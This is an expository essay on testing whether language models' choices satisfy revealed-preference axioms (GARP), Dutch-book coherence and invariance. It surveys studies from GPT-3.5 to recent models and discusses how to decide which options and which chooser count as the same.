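A high score means little if random choices would usually earn one too. The standard check is to simulate choosers that pick a random point on each budget line and count how many satisfy GARP. In the fruit example, a random purchase at the first prices is strictly affordable at the second prices if it contains fewer than 3⅓ apples. The number of apples is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so the chance of this is one third. The chance that the second purchase is strictly affordable at the first prices is also one third. Choices violate GARP only if both happen, which has a probability of 1/9, so with only these two budgets about 89% of random choosers would pass.

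### GPT-3.5 goes shopping

The first well-known application to a language model is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker and divide 100 points between two goods. The pair was either two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They did 100 runs for each pair at temperature 0, and each run had 25 tasks with randomly generated prices. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and assigned each to one of three versions of the tasks.

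| Goods | GPT-3.5 runs satisfying GARP | Mean index, GPT-3.5 | Mean index, people | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 fixed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now and later | 89 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 81 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 92 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

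Random choice can't explain the high scores, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP on these budgets, but a simple rule might. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function with a weight α on one good and a parameter ρ for how readily the model substitutes one good for the other. For GPT-3.5, α was between 0.501 and 0.512 and ρ between 0.466 and 0.520 for all four pairs of goods. The estimates for people varied far more, with ρ ranging from 0.330 to 0.981.

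If α and ρ are both exactly 0.5, the formula divides the points in proportion to how much each point buys. When a point buys two units of A or one unit of B, the model spends two thirds of its points on A. Anyone can follow that rule without knowing what A and B are, and it never violates GARP. It also passes the team's extra check against trivial patterns of choice, because the model buys less of a good as its price rises. The near-identical estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 was doing something like this, using the same calculation for altruism as for tomatoes.

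The two right-hand columns of the table weaken the case that GPT-3.5 has a general ability to choose consistently. The standard prompt gave prices in the form "1 point = X units". When the team wrote them as "Y points = 1 unit", the scores dropped sharply, even though the budgets were the same. They also dropped when the model had to pick from 11 points on the budget line. People's scores fell in some tasks too, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 fell back on common phrases such as "50-50 split" when the format was unfamiliar. That can explain only part of the drop, because a model that always split its points evenly would have satisfied GARP.

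The study also used only two goods. With two goods, any violation of GARP includes a direct contradiction between two purchases, like the one over the fruit. Longer cycles without such a contradiction need at least three goods, so the study barely tested what most people mean by transitivity.

### More models and more goods

Researchers have since reused the method on other models and subjects. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gave the risk task and the stranger task to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small open-weight models. Andrews cites a 2024 study by Seror that applied GARP to moral choices and found that choices varied between models. Andrews also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which prompts that assigned expert roles lowered compliance. Rawat concludes from this literature that models look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others. He recommends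 using the tests to diagnose a particular system rather than as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

Andrews suggests that GARP may be a more demanding test in richer settings than those Chen and colleagues used, since language models can answer far more questions than people can. Adding budgets does make the test more demanding, but adding goods probably doesn't. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions on prices, the share of random choosers that satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In one example with two budgets, adding a third good raises the share from 82% to 95%.

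In at least one step of any cycle, the agent could afford the bundle it rejected even though prices, averaged over all goods, were higher than when it bought that bundle. That can happen only if the bundle is concentrated on the few goods that were cheaper. A random chooser facing many goods tends to spend a little on each, so it seldom buys such a bundle and seldom produces a cycle.

Asking about more budgets helps, but slowly. With prices that vary about as much as in real grocery data, more than 90% of random choosers pass a test with 10 budgets and 9 goods. With 20 budgets, it takes 13 goods to reach that level. A tester who wants to catch long cycles would probably do best with three or four goods and hundreds of budgets whose lines cross often. (A real model's mistakes won't be uniformly random, so these percentages are only a guide to how many it would get away with.)

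### Dutch books

Andrews wants to make such tests a general method for evaluating AI systems. A tester would generate choice problems, put them to the model and calculate a penalty for inconsistent answers. The tester would not need an answer key or human ratings. Andrews describes three versions, for probabilities, budgets and portfolios.

The version for probabilities uses a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to rain tomorrow and a 60% probability to no rain. By those figures, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If the model buys both tickets for $1.20, exactly one pays out, so it loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent regards as fair but that is certain to lose it money.

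The incoherence is often less obvious. A model might give 50% to rain in Boston, 50% to rain in New York, 20% to rain in both and 70% to rain in at least one. Each figure is plausible alone, but the first three imply that the last should be 80%. Suppose a ticket on each event pays $1 if the event happens. At the model's prices, a bettor can sell it the first two tickets for a total of $1.00 and buy the last two from it for 90 cents. The payouts cancel because each side holds one winning ticket if it rains in one city, two if it rains in both and none if it stays dry. The bettor therefore keeps 10 cents whatever the weather.

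De Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a set of stated probabilities if and only if those probabilities fit some probability function. The "if" part holds because every bet priced at such probabilities has an expected profit of zero under that function, so no combination of bets can make a profit in every case.

The penalty is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In the first example, the bettor makes 20 cents on two $1 tickets, so the penalty is 0.1. A computer can quickly calculate the penalty from the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events, without waiting to see whether it rains.

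Language models do fail such tests. Andrews cites Zhu and Griffiths, who found systematic incoherence in several model families, and Paleka and colleagues, who found substantial violations even in models that reason at length. Paleka and colleagues also found that consistency predicted accuracy, so checking coherence may help us judge forecasts before we know their outcomes.

### Penalties for budgets and portfolios

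For budgets, Andrews uses Afriat's theorem and sets the penalty to 1 minus the efficiency index, which gives 0.2 for the fruit. The index can miss a violation when two baskets cost exactly the same. Suppose the model's second purchase had been 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ pears, which costs exactly 10 points at both sets of prices. The choices would still violate GARP, because the first purchase reveals that 2 apples and 4 pears are at least as good as this basket, and the second reveals that they are worse. But reducing the budgets by any amount removes the first comparison, so the index is 1 and the penalty is 0. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions and the model always spends its whole budget. Real prompts round prices to a few digits, so ties are rare but possible. Indices based on money pumps avoid this flaw, but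 they can jump when a purchase changes slightly.

A model could pass both tests and still fail to combine its beliefs and desires properly. To test for this, Andrews uses a 2015 theorem about portfolios by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. The agent buys tickets that each pay $1 in one state of the world and nothing otherwise. Suppose rain tickets cost 2 points and dry tickets cost 1, and a model with 10 points buys 4 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. Later the prices are swapped, and the model spends 100 points on 20 rain tickets and 40 dry ones. These choices satisfy GARP, because the model couldn't have afforded the larger portfolio on the first occasion.

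Yet no single set of beliefs explains them, if the model maximises expected utility and an extra dollar is never worth more to it when it has more dollars already. Such an agent balances its purchases so that the probability of a state, times the value of an extra dollar there, is proportional to the ticket's price. Write μ for probability and u′(x) for the value of an extra dollar when the agent has x. On the first occasion,

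μ(rain)u′(4) = 2μ(dry)u′(2).

Since u′(4) is no larger than u′(2), the model must assign rain at least twice the probability of dry weather. By the same reasoning, its second portfolio implies that it assigns dry weather at least twice the probability of rain.

Echenique and Saito's axiom generalises this argument. It applies to any list of pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff first in each pair, in which each state and each occasion of choice appears as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones. For each pair, the tester divides the price of the ticket with the larger payoff by the price of the ticket with the smaller one, then multiplies the ratios together. The axiom requires the product to be at most 1. Because the list is balanced, the unknown probabilities cancel, so the tester doesn't have to know them. The rain and dry tickets give (2/1) × (2/1) = 4, which violates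 the axiom. The choices satisfy the axiom if and only if they maximise expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero, and some increasing, concave utility function.

To calculate a penalty, Andrews ignores pairs of payoffs that are nearly equal. He counts a pair only if the larger payoff, multiplied by e, still exceeds the smaller one, and finds the highest e at which no violation remains. In both portfolios the smaller payoff is half the larger, so e and the penalty are both 0.5. The three examples have penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, but these are in different units, so the portfolios aren't necessarily the worst of the three.

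Andrews found no study that had run this test on a language model. A failure would need careful interpretation, because an agent can fail for sensible reasons. An agent that needs its first few dollars more urgently when it rains could sensibly have bought both portfolios above, but the axiom excludes it. The axiom also excludes aversion to unknown probabilities, which some people might want in a cautious system. Weaker versions of the test allow for each of these.

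### What a pass proves

Andrews argues that once a model passes one of these tests, the same data can show nothing more about whether it is rational in the relevant sense. If a model's purchases satisfy GARP, some utility function fits all of them, so every other consequence of utility maximisation must also hold in those purchases. A list of separate checks gives no such guarantee, because the model might always fail the next one.

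The claim is correct, but it covers only the choices already collected and the standard tested. The next budget might produce a violation, and the rain and dry tickets show that data can satisfy GARP and still rule out expected utility. If the budget lines never cross, every possible set of purchases passes, because no choice on those budgets could violate GARP. Anyone relying on Andrews's guarantee therefore also has to check how often random choosers pass.

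Andrews would keep the model in one role throughout a batch of questions, since it isn't clear that a model playing a grocer should agree with the same model playing a banker. He would also describe the same problem in several ways and count any inconsistency between the answers as a violation. This would have caught much of the inconsistency that averaging hides in other studies.

Andrews concedes that coherence does not determine a model's objective. A model that gives a 99% chance of snow in Singapore tomorrow and a 1% chance of no snow is safe from Dutch books on those two bets. A model that spends half its budget on each good, whatever the goods are, gets a perfect efficiency score. Andrews also proposes using the penalties in training, where this limitation matters more because a model could reduce its penalty to zero by adopting an empty rule of this kind. He presents the penalties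 as an addition to other ways of evaluating and training models, and says that a coherent model's beliefs and goals could both be terrible.

### Prices on someone else's behalf

Shopping assistants already depend on a language model's answers fitting one utility function. A user describes what she wants, the assistant asks the model what various items are worth to her, and a program uses the answers to pick the best offer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (August 2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested whether the answers are consistent enough for this use.

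The first question asked for the most the user would pay for a single item. The second described two offers with their listed prices and asked how much the price of the second offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model's answers to the first question are $400 for flight A, which costs $360, and $300 for flight B, which costs $220. Flight A is then worth $40 more to the user than it costs, and flight B is worth $80 more, so B's price would have to rise by $40 to make her indifferent. If the model's answer to the second question is a rise of $10, no single set of values fits its answers. If its answer is that B's price would have to fall by $20, the first method implies that she prefers B and the second that she prefers A.

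Ford and colleagues wrote nine user descriptions, three each for flights, apartments and hotels, and asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each. For each description, they looked for the item values that came closest to reproducing all the average answers. They placed no restriction on those values, so a model could not fail for having unusual tastes. The remaining errors were too large to be chance for all nine descriptions with five of the models, and for four descriptions with Qwen 3.6 27B.

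In the table, the typical error is a percentage of the average listed price. A conflict is a statistically significant difference between two estimates of the same quantity.

| Model | Typical error: flights | Apartments | Hotels | Conflicts between the two questions (of 48) | Clear reversals of preference (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
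| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

The number of conflicts is a poor way to rank the models. Qwen has the fewest conflicts but the largest error on hotels, about $247. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes real conflicts harder to detect and inflates the measured error. The hotel questions were structured differently from the others, so the table doesn't show that models are worse at hotels.

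The team also compared direct answers about two offers with the sum of two answers that compared each offer with a third. The two results disagreed less consistently, in 6 of 96 comparisons for Qwen and 66 for Claude Opus 4.8. In a small extra test, the team split a change in one feature, such as a flight's length, into smaller steps. Every model's error was larger with 8 or 16 steps than with 2.

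This test is much stricter than GARP because the model has to get the amounts right as well as the order. Most of the conflicts were about amounts. Where the answers were clear enough to tell, a program that only had to pick the better of two offers would usually have made the same choice using either kind of question.

The test also assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, which isn't true for every rational buyer. A traveller with only $400 might pay all of it for either of two hotel rooms and still prefer one of them. Her maximum price would be $400 for each room, but if both cost $300, she might pay $80 more for the better one. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such binding budgets. Budgets could explain some of the hotel errors but are less likely to explain the flight errors, which were under $20.

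Another possible cause is that only the question about two offers mentions listed prices. A model asked about a single item may be guessing what such items usually cost, not what this user would pay. The study can't show whether this is the cause, or which of the two answers is closer to the user's real preferences. What people say they would pay also depends on how they are asked. To find out whether a model is less consistent than the person it shops for, a tester would have to ask that person the same questions, which Ford and colleagues leave for later work.

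## When two options, or two choosers, count as the same

A guest is offered a bowl of two apples and takes one. On another evening the bowl holds only one apple, and she takes nothing because it would be rude to take the last one. The economist Amartya Sen discussed a guest like this in 1993. She has reversed her preference if her options are "an apple" and "nothing", but she has been consistent if taking the last apple counts as a different option from taking one of two.

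Every test of an axiom compares at least two answers, so the tester has to judge that the options were the same each time and that the same chooser gave every answer. Neither judgment follows from the axioms. The second matters because two guests with different manners could give conflicting answers without either changing her mind.

### Redescribing a violation away

The Allais choices can become consistent in the same way as the guest's. Suppose $1 million has a utility of 1, $5 million has 1.2 and nothing has 0, but winning nothing after turning down a certain million has −2 because of the regret. Lottery A, the certain million, is worth 1. Lottery B is worth

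0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99.

The other choice offers no certain million to turn down, so C is worth 0.11 and D is worth 0.12. This agent maximises expected utility by taking A and D, as many people do.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) prove a general version of this in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. Preferences that depend on what would have happened under the other option can still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, as long as the description of each outcome includes that counterfactual result. If the description covers only what the agent actually receives, the same preferences can violate the axioms.

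One of their examples uses a formula for regret from the 1980s. If the agent receives y dollars when the other option would have paid z, the utility is

y + 1 − exp(−λ(y − z)).

The pleasure of having chosen well never adds more than 1 to utility, while regret grows exponentially with the amount missed. If λ = 0.0025 and the two lotteries in each pair pay out independently, a certain $3,000 has an expected utility of about 2,991, against 2,839 for an 80% chance of $4,000. When the chances fall to 25% for the $3,000 and 20% for the $4,000, the expected utilities become −2,554 and 439, mainly because missing $4,000 causes far more regret than missing $3,000. The agent therefore switches from the smaller prize to the larger one, which is the common ratio effect.

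Dividing options more finely has no natural stopping point. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. If "A instead of B" counts as a different outcome from "A instead of C", and B and C are divided the same way, the three options become six. Each of the six appears in only one choice, so no cycle remains. The same method can remove the inconsistency from any behaviour.

It does have a price. Completeness now requires the model to rank "A instead of B" against "A instead of C", and no tester can offer that pair as a real choice. (A tester can still ask about it in words. A model that claims to dislike taking the last apple should also rank taking it below taking one of two.)

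### Which differences count

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that could justify a preference between them. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to a mountaineering trip because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying would be cowardly. If turning down the mountaineering trip really does make staying at home worse, then staying at home after turning it down is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome, and his preferences don't form a cycle. Otherwise the two are the same outcome, and his preferences are intransitive.

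Broome's rule gives a clear answer for many tests of language models. Nothing could justify preferring $20 as the first item on a list to the same $20 as the second item, so if a model's choice depends on the order, we can't defend it by describing the two as different options.

The drawback is that consistency now depends on substantive values. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in thinking that reason can't be used to judge what an agent wants, only whether its wants fit together. If Broome is right, nobody can tell whether they fit together without first deciding which wants are justified. Broome accepts this and takes it as a reason to reject the Humean position.

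Koch and colleagues report an exchange that shows how much can depend on those values. Gelman and Mikhaeil described a choice between two gambles, one with a 1/6 chance of death and one with a 1/7 chance. They then supposed a utility function that gives the first gamble 1 point when it spares someone the second would have killed, and gives the second half a point in the reverse case. If the gambles are independent, the first scores 5/6 × 1/7, or about 0.12, and the second scores 0.5 × 6/7 × 1/6, or about 0.07. The first gamble scores higher even though it is more likely to kill, which seems absurd.

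Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a bail decision. A judge can either release a defendant, with a 1/6 chance of a new arrest before trial, or impose cash bail, with a 1/7 chance. A judge who thinks it is worse for the state to cause a new offence than to fail to prevent one may reasonably choose release. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so anyone who rejects the first ranking but accepts the second is relying on a view about guns and courts.

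One way to avoid this is to count outcomes as different when the agent cares about the difference. That helps with the guest, who can explain her manners, but it excuses too much, because one could equally say that a model that always picks the first option cares whether an option comes first.

When a model chooses on someone's behalf, that person's concerns can provide a better way to decide whether two options count as the same. An investor doesn't care whether a portfolio was labeled A or B in the prompt, so an assistant whose advice depends on the label is serving her badly. This standard depends on her purposes, but it is enough for most practical tests. It doesn't help a tester who wants to know whether a model has consistent preferences of its own.

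### Twelve models and 170 portfolios

In their July 2026 study of portfolio choices, Buchanan and Foster tested directly whether models treat the same option alike in different surroundings. They built 170 portfolios, with expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%, and asked twelve models to choose between them. They scored the answers on six indices, each of which has a maximum of 1:

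- Completeness is the total probability on the permitted labels.
- Reflexivity, or label symmetry, concerns prompts in which A and B are the same portfolio. The score is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / [P(A) + P(B)].
- Monotonicity requires a model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk.
- Transitivity requires that when two choices imply a ranking of three portfolios, the third choice agree with it.
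- Continuity requires that as one portfolio changes gradually from worse to better than another, the model pass through a point of indifference.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding a third portfolio, worse than both of the others, leave the odds between those two unchanged. If the log-odds change by D, the score is 2 / (1 + exp|D|).

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The last column below gives the estimated risk aversion, β. Buchanan and Foster estimated it by fitting the formula μ − β(μ² + σ²) to the choices, where μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent.

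| Model | Transitivity | Label symmetry | Irrelevant alternatives | Risk aversion β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
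| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

All twelve models are averse to risk, but to different degrees. A user might have to choose between a risky portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, and a safe one with a 6% return and a standard deviation of 10%. At Qwen's β of 0.003, the risky portfolio scores 7.0 and the safe one 5.6. At Ministral's 0.011, the scores are −1.0 and 4.5. A user who leaves this decision to a model will therefore get the risky portfolio from Qwen and the safe one from Ministral.

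Buchanan and Foster call independence of irrelevant alternatives the weakest axiom, but label symmetry scores lower in eleven of the twelve models. A low label symmetry score doesn't by itself mean that a model violates any preference axiom, because an agent that is indifferent between two identical portfolios may choose the one labeled A every time. The habit matters mainly if it also affects choices between portfolios that differ.

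The appendix to Buchanan and Foster's paper contradicts their claim that position bias has no economic consequence. It counts how often the seven open-weight models pick the same position after the portfolios swap places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had about the same estimated utility. A mistake between nearly equal portfolios costs an investor little each time, but trade-offs are the choices for which investors need advice.

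Gemma 4's score of 0.122 for irrelevant alternatives corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds between two portfolios when a worse third one is added. The guest with the apples switched choices, but a model can get a low score without switching, because even a large change in the odds may not reverse which portfolio it favours.

### What first place is worth

Both of these indices also favour models that respond weakly to everything. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score on both, and Gemma 4 has the worst or joint worst. Gemma 4's logits respond nearly forty times as strongly to expected return as Llama's do, so a bias worth the same amount of money shifts Llama's logits much less and gives it a better score.

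Dividing each shift by the model's sensitivity to return corrects for this. On Buchanan and Foster's estimates, Llama 3.1 8B favours the first option by the equivalent of about 4.5 percentage points of return, while Gemma 4 favours the second by about 0.4. Adding an irrelevant portfolio shifts the comparison by about 4.2 points for Llama and 1.8 for Gemma 4, the smallest shift among the open-weight models. These conversions are rough, because the indices are averages and the position effect varies between sets of portfolios, even changing direction for Qwen 3 8B. Still, they reverse the two models' order on the index, and an investor would care more about percentage points than about the index.

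When Buchanan and Foster told four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the position effect grew in all four, even after the same correction. These models have only 8 or 9 billion parameters each, so the result may not hold for larger systems that reason at length.

### Four ways to change a prompt

Decision theorists use "invariance" to mean that a choice should not change when the same options are merely relabelled, reordered or redescribed. Whether a changed answer violates invariance depends on what the tester changed.

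The simplest case is two options that differ only in their labels. If a model picks a portfolio called A but rejects the same portfolio in the same position when it is called X, no plausible value explains the difference. Many tests can't isolate the effect of the label because they swap two portfolios between A and B, which changes both the letter and the position of each. Buchanan and Foster also tried randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position matters more than the letters.

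Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, reached a similar conclusion with a question about deadlines. They offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. In some prompts the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the $20,000 could meet the deadline. The model still picked the ten-year option 47% to 53% of the time. Its choice followed the order of the options, so it wasn't guessing at random. The format of the labels and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

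The same model's choices were stable under reordering when the prompt set no deadline, so the result of an order-effect test on one kind of question can't be assumed to hold for another. The team also tested 29 other models on the questions. Only frontier models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose the deliverable option in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models seemed to do this using a crude rule that broke down at longer deadlines.

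Order effects like these are inconsistencies unless the model is indifferent between the options and breaks ties by position, or the order carries information, as when a shop lists its recommended product first. A prompt can rule out the second case by stating that the order is random.

Rewording is harder to judge, because someone has to decide that two wordings are equivalent. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most subjects preferred a programme to a gamble when told that under the programme "200 people will be saved", but most preferred the gamble when told that under the same programme "400 people will die". The usual verdict is that the subjects were inconsistent. Some critics reply that "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, so the two descriptions may not be equivalent.

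That defence is weaker for Buchanan and Foster's rewordings, which presented the same returns and standard deviations in full sentences, in a compact list, and in sentences with slightly different verbs. Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion fell from 0.009 with the full sentences to 0.0002 with the list, enough to reverse the fitted choice between the two portfolios above. Ministral's fell from 0.011 to 0.004, close to Gemma 4's, which barely changed. Some of the differences between models in the table therefore reflect how each model reacts to one particular wording.

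Changing the number of options can create a new question, even when it looks like rewording. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 more than a thousand moral dilemmas, each with six possible actions that expressed values such as care, authority and sanctity. The models saw the actions one at a time, in pairs, in threes and all together. GPT-4o seldom picked the sanctity option from several, but often accepted it when asked about it alone. Llama 3 70B often picked the authority option from several, but rejected it when asked about it alone.

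A single ranking can explain either pattern, though Jotautaitė and colleagues treat both as inconsistent. A model asked about a single action is comparing it with not doing it, but the longer lists don't include "none of these". GPT-4o may rank sanctity above doing nothing and below care, while Llama may rank doing nothing first and authority second. Comparing choices from pairs with choices from sets of three would be a fairer test, because every option would then come from the same list of six.

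If a tester tells a model to be a cautious adviser and then tells it to maximise returns, different choices show that the model followed instructions. A model that ignored them would be more worrying. The two sets of answers conflict only if they are supposed to come from one chooser.

### Which chooser is under test

Andrews's advice to keep a model in one role throughout a test matters for interpreting Wen's finding that expert-role prompts lower compliance with GARP. A drop within a single role would mean that the role makes the model's choices less consistent. But combining purchases made in different roles can cause violations even if each role is perfectly consistent. In the earlier fruit example, no utility function fits both purchases. If the model made the first as a banker and the second as a grocer, the purchases conflict only if the two roles count as one chooser.

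At least four things could count as the chooser. The most basic is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which stay the same in every conversation. A test of the weights would have to cover all prompts, and any model that follows instructions would fail it, because it will favour tea when playing a tea drinker and coffee when playing a coffee drinker. It is more useful to ask how much of the model's behaviour stays the same when the prompt changes.

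Whether a preference can reasonably be called a property of the weights varies even between models whose answers look alike. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers in two or three stages, with different mixtures of Democratic and Republican opinions. They then tried several ways of changing the models' answers, including a method called Override that leaves the weights unchanged. Among Llama 3.1 8B models trained in two stages, Override had a flip rate of 2% in those that leaned Republican after both stages, 10% in those that were neutral after the first and leaned Republican after the second, and 58% in those that were neutral after both. It is reasonable to call the preference a property of the weights in the first group, but much less so in the last.

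The chooser could also be the character that a prompt sets up, such as the banker. A character can have stable preferences that the weights as a whole lack, but it exists only as long as the prompt keeps the model in that role. A still narrower option is to treat the model in each conversation as a separate chooser, since a model may be consistent within one conversation and choose differently in the next.

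The last candidate is a deployed agent that keeps notes between tasks. Its developer may replace the underlying model while the notes, the name and the customers stay the same. If the agent's choices then change, one could say that the agent changed its mind or that a new chooser replaced it. Neither would violate the axioms, which constrain an agent's preferences at any given moment and allow them to change over time.

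In practice, choices should usually count as one chooser's when somebody relies on them together. An investor who asks an assistant for advice in a new conversation every month builds one portfolio from all the answers, so she needs the assistant to be consistent across conversations. If two strangers describe different goals and get different advice from the same weights, the difference isn't a problem for either of them.

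### Which part of the chooser has the preferences

After choosing the unit, we still have to decide which part of it to call its preferences. *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, by the philosopher Aronowitz, discusses a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. When she notices that the menu also has Lanzhou noodles, which she has always liked less than Xi'an noodles, she wants the Xi'an noodles instead of the eggplant. Psychologists have documented this effect in people many times, and it seems irrational, since a dish she won't order shouldn't affect her choice between the other two.

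Aronowitz compares two explanations that use the same mathematics. In the first, which she adapts from Howes and colleagues, the diner has fixed values for all three dishes but is uncertain what they are. Suppose she knows that eggplant is worth 5.1 to her, while Xi'an noodles are equally likely to be worth 4 or 6, an average of 5, and Lanzhou noodles are equally likely to be worth 3 or 5. She also remembers that Xi'an noodles are better than Lanzhou noodles. This is certain to be true if Xi'an noodles are worth 6, but has only an even chance of being true if they are worth 4. Her memory therefore raises the chance that they are worth 6 from 1/2 to 2/3, and their expected value to about 5.3, so she orders them instead of the eggplant. She has made good use of evidence about her own tastes, and her underlying preferences have not changed.

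The other explanation adapts an idea from Thomas Icard. It drops the fixed values and identifies the diner's preferences with her dispositions to produce one ranking or another. Icard compares this to a Galton box, in which balls fall through rows of pegs and pile up in a bell curve. Each ball is a sample from the curve, but nothing in the box records the curve. On this account, the diner has no stable preference behind her choices, and her preferences themselves depend on the menu.

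Both explanations predict the same orders, so watching what she orders won't show which is right. Aronowitz argues that the problem is hard to solve even in principle, and that picking whichever model is closer to the ideal agent doesn't solve it.

Language models raise a similar problem. One can treat the logits as the model's preferences and the random draw as an error in expressing them, or treat the whole pattern of probabilities as its preferences. Researchers can look inside a model, so they have more evidence than a diner's orders provide. But Buchanan and Foster's results count against the first interpretation, because adding a worse portfolio changes the logits themselves. Anyone who thinks the model has fixed preferences has to look for them earlier in the computation, before the menu affects it.

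### An assistant that misreads the menu

A model can also have fixed preferences and apply them to the wrong options. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) study an AI that misinterprets a menu of options and picks its favourite from the menu as it understands it. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting paper on political polarisation from the economics literature. The AI recommends an article from a political science journal because it has a broader idea of economics than the user does.

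Suppose an assistant prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, but mistakes tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea. Offered tea and coffee, it believes it is choosing between coffee and juice, so it recommends coffee. Offered all three, it recommends tea. Offered coffee and juice, it also recommends tea, which wasn't offered. The assistant's preferences are transitive, but its first two answers violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, which requires that an agent that chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available.

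A tester can work out the whole pattern of confusion in this case by offering one item at a time. The assistant answers "coffee" when offered only tea, "juice" when offered only coffee, and "tea" when offered only juice. Kops and Tsakas prove that whenever the misreading is a consistent relabelling like this one, the choices fully determine both the relabelling and the preferences.

When an AI misreads menus in a less orderly way, its choices reveal less about its preferences. Suppose we know only that adding items to a menu never removes anything from the AI's version of it. If the AI picks y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that contains the small one, it was still considering y when it picked x, so it must prefer x to y. Choices can fit this model if and only if such inferences never form a cycle, but the inferences often leave part of the ranking undetermined. All of an AI's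 recommendations may then agree with a user's preferences even though its own ranking differs from hers.

The condition may not hold for language models, since a model could notice an item in a list of three and overlook it in a list of fifty. Without the condition, a tester can't learn anything about a model's ranking from its choices, even if it never recommends anything off the menu, because its version of each menu might have contained only the item it picked. Kops and Tsakas show that such choices fit every possible ranking, much as unlimited redescription lets any behaviour satisfy the axioms. Their theory also assumes that the AI always gives the same answer to the same menu, which most language models don't. A tester can still use one-item menus, or ask the model to restate the options before it chooses, to find out whether it is comparing the items on the list.

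## Whether inconsistent preferences can be exploited

An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can lose money to a trader who knows this and has the items to offer. Suppose the agent holds C and $3, and would pay $1 to swap any item for one it prefers. The trader offers B for C and $1, then A for B and $1, and then C for A and $1. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with C again and no money. This is the standard example of a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but leave it worse off by its own preferences. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) discusses it as a reason to think cyclic preferences are irrational.

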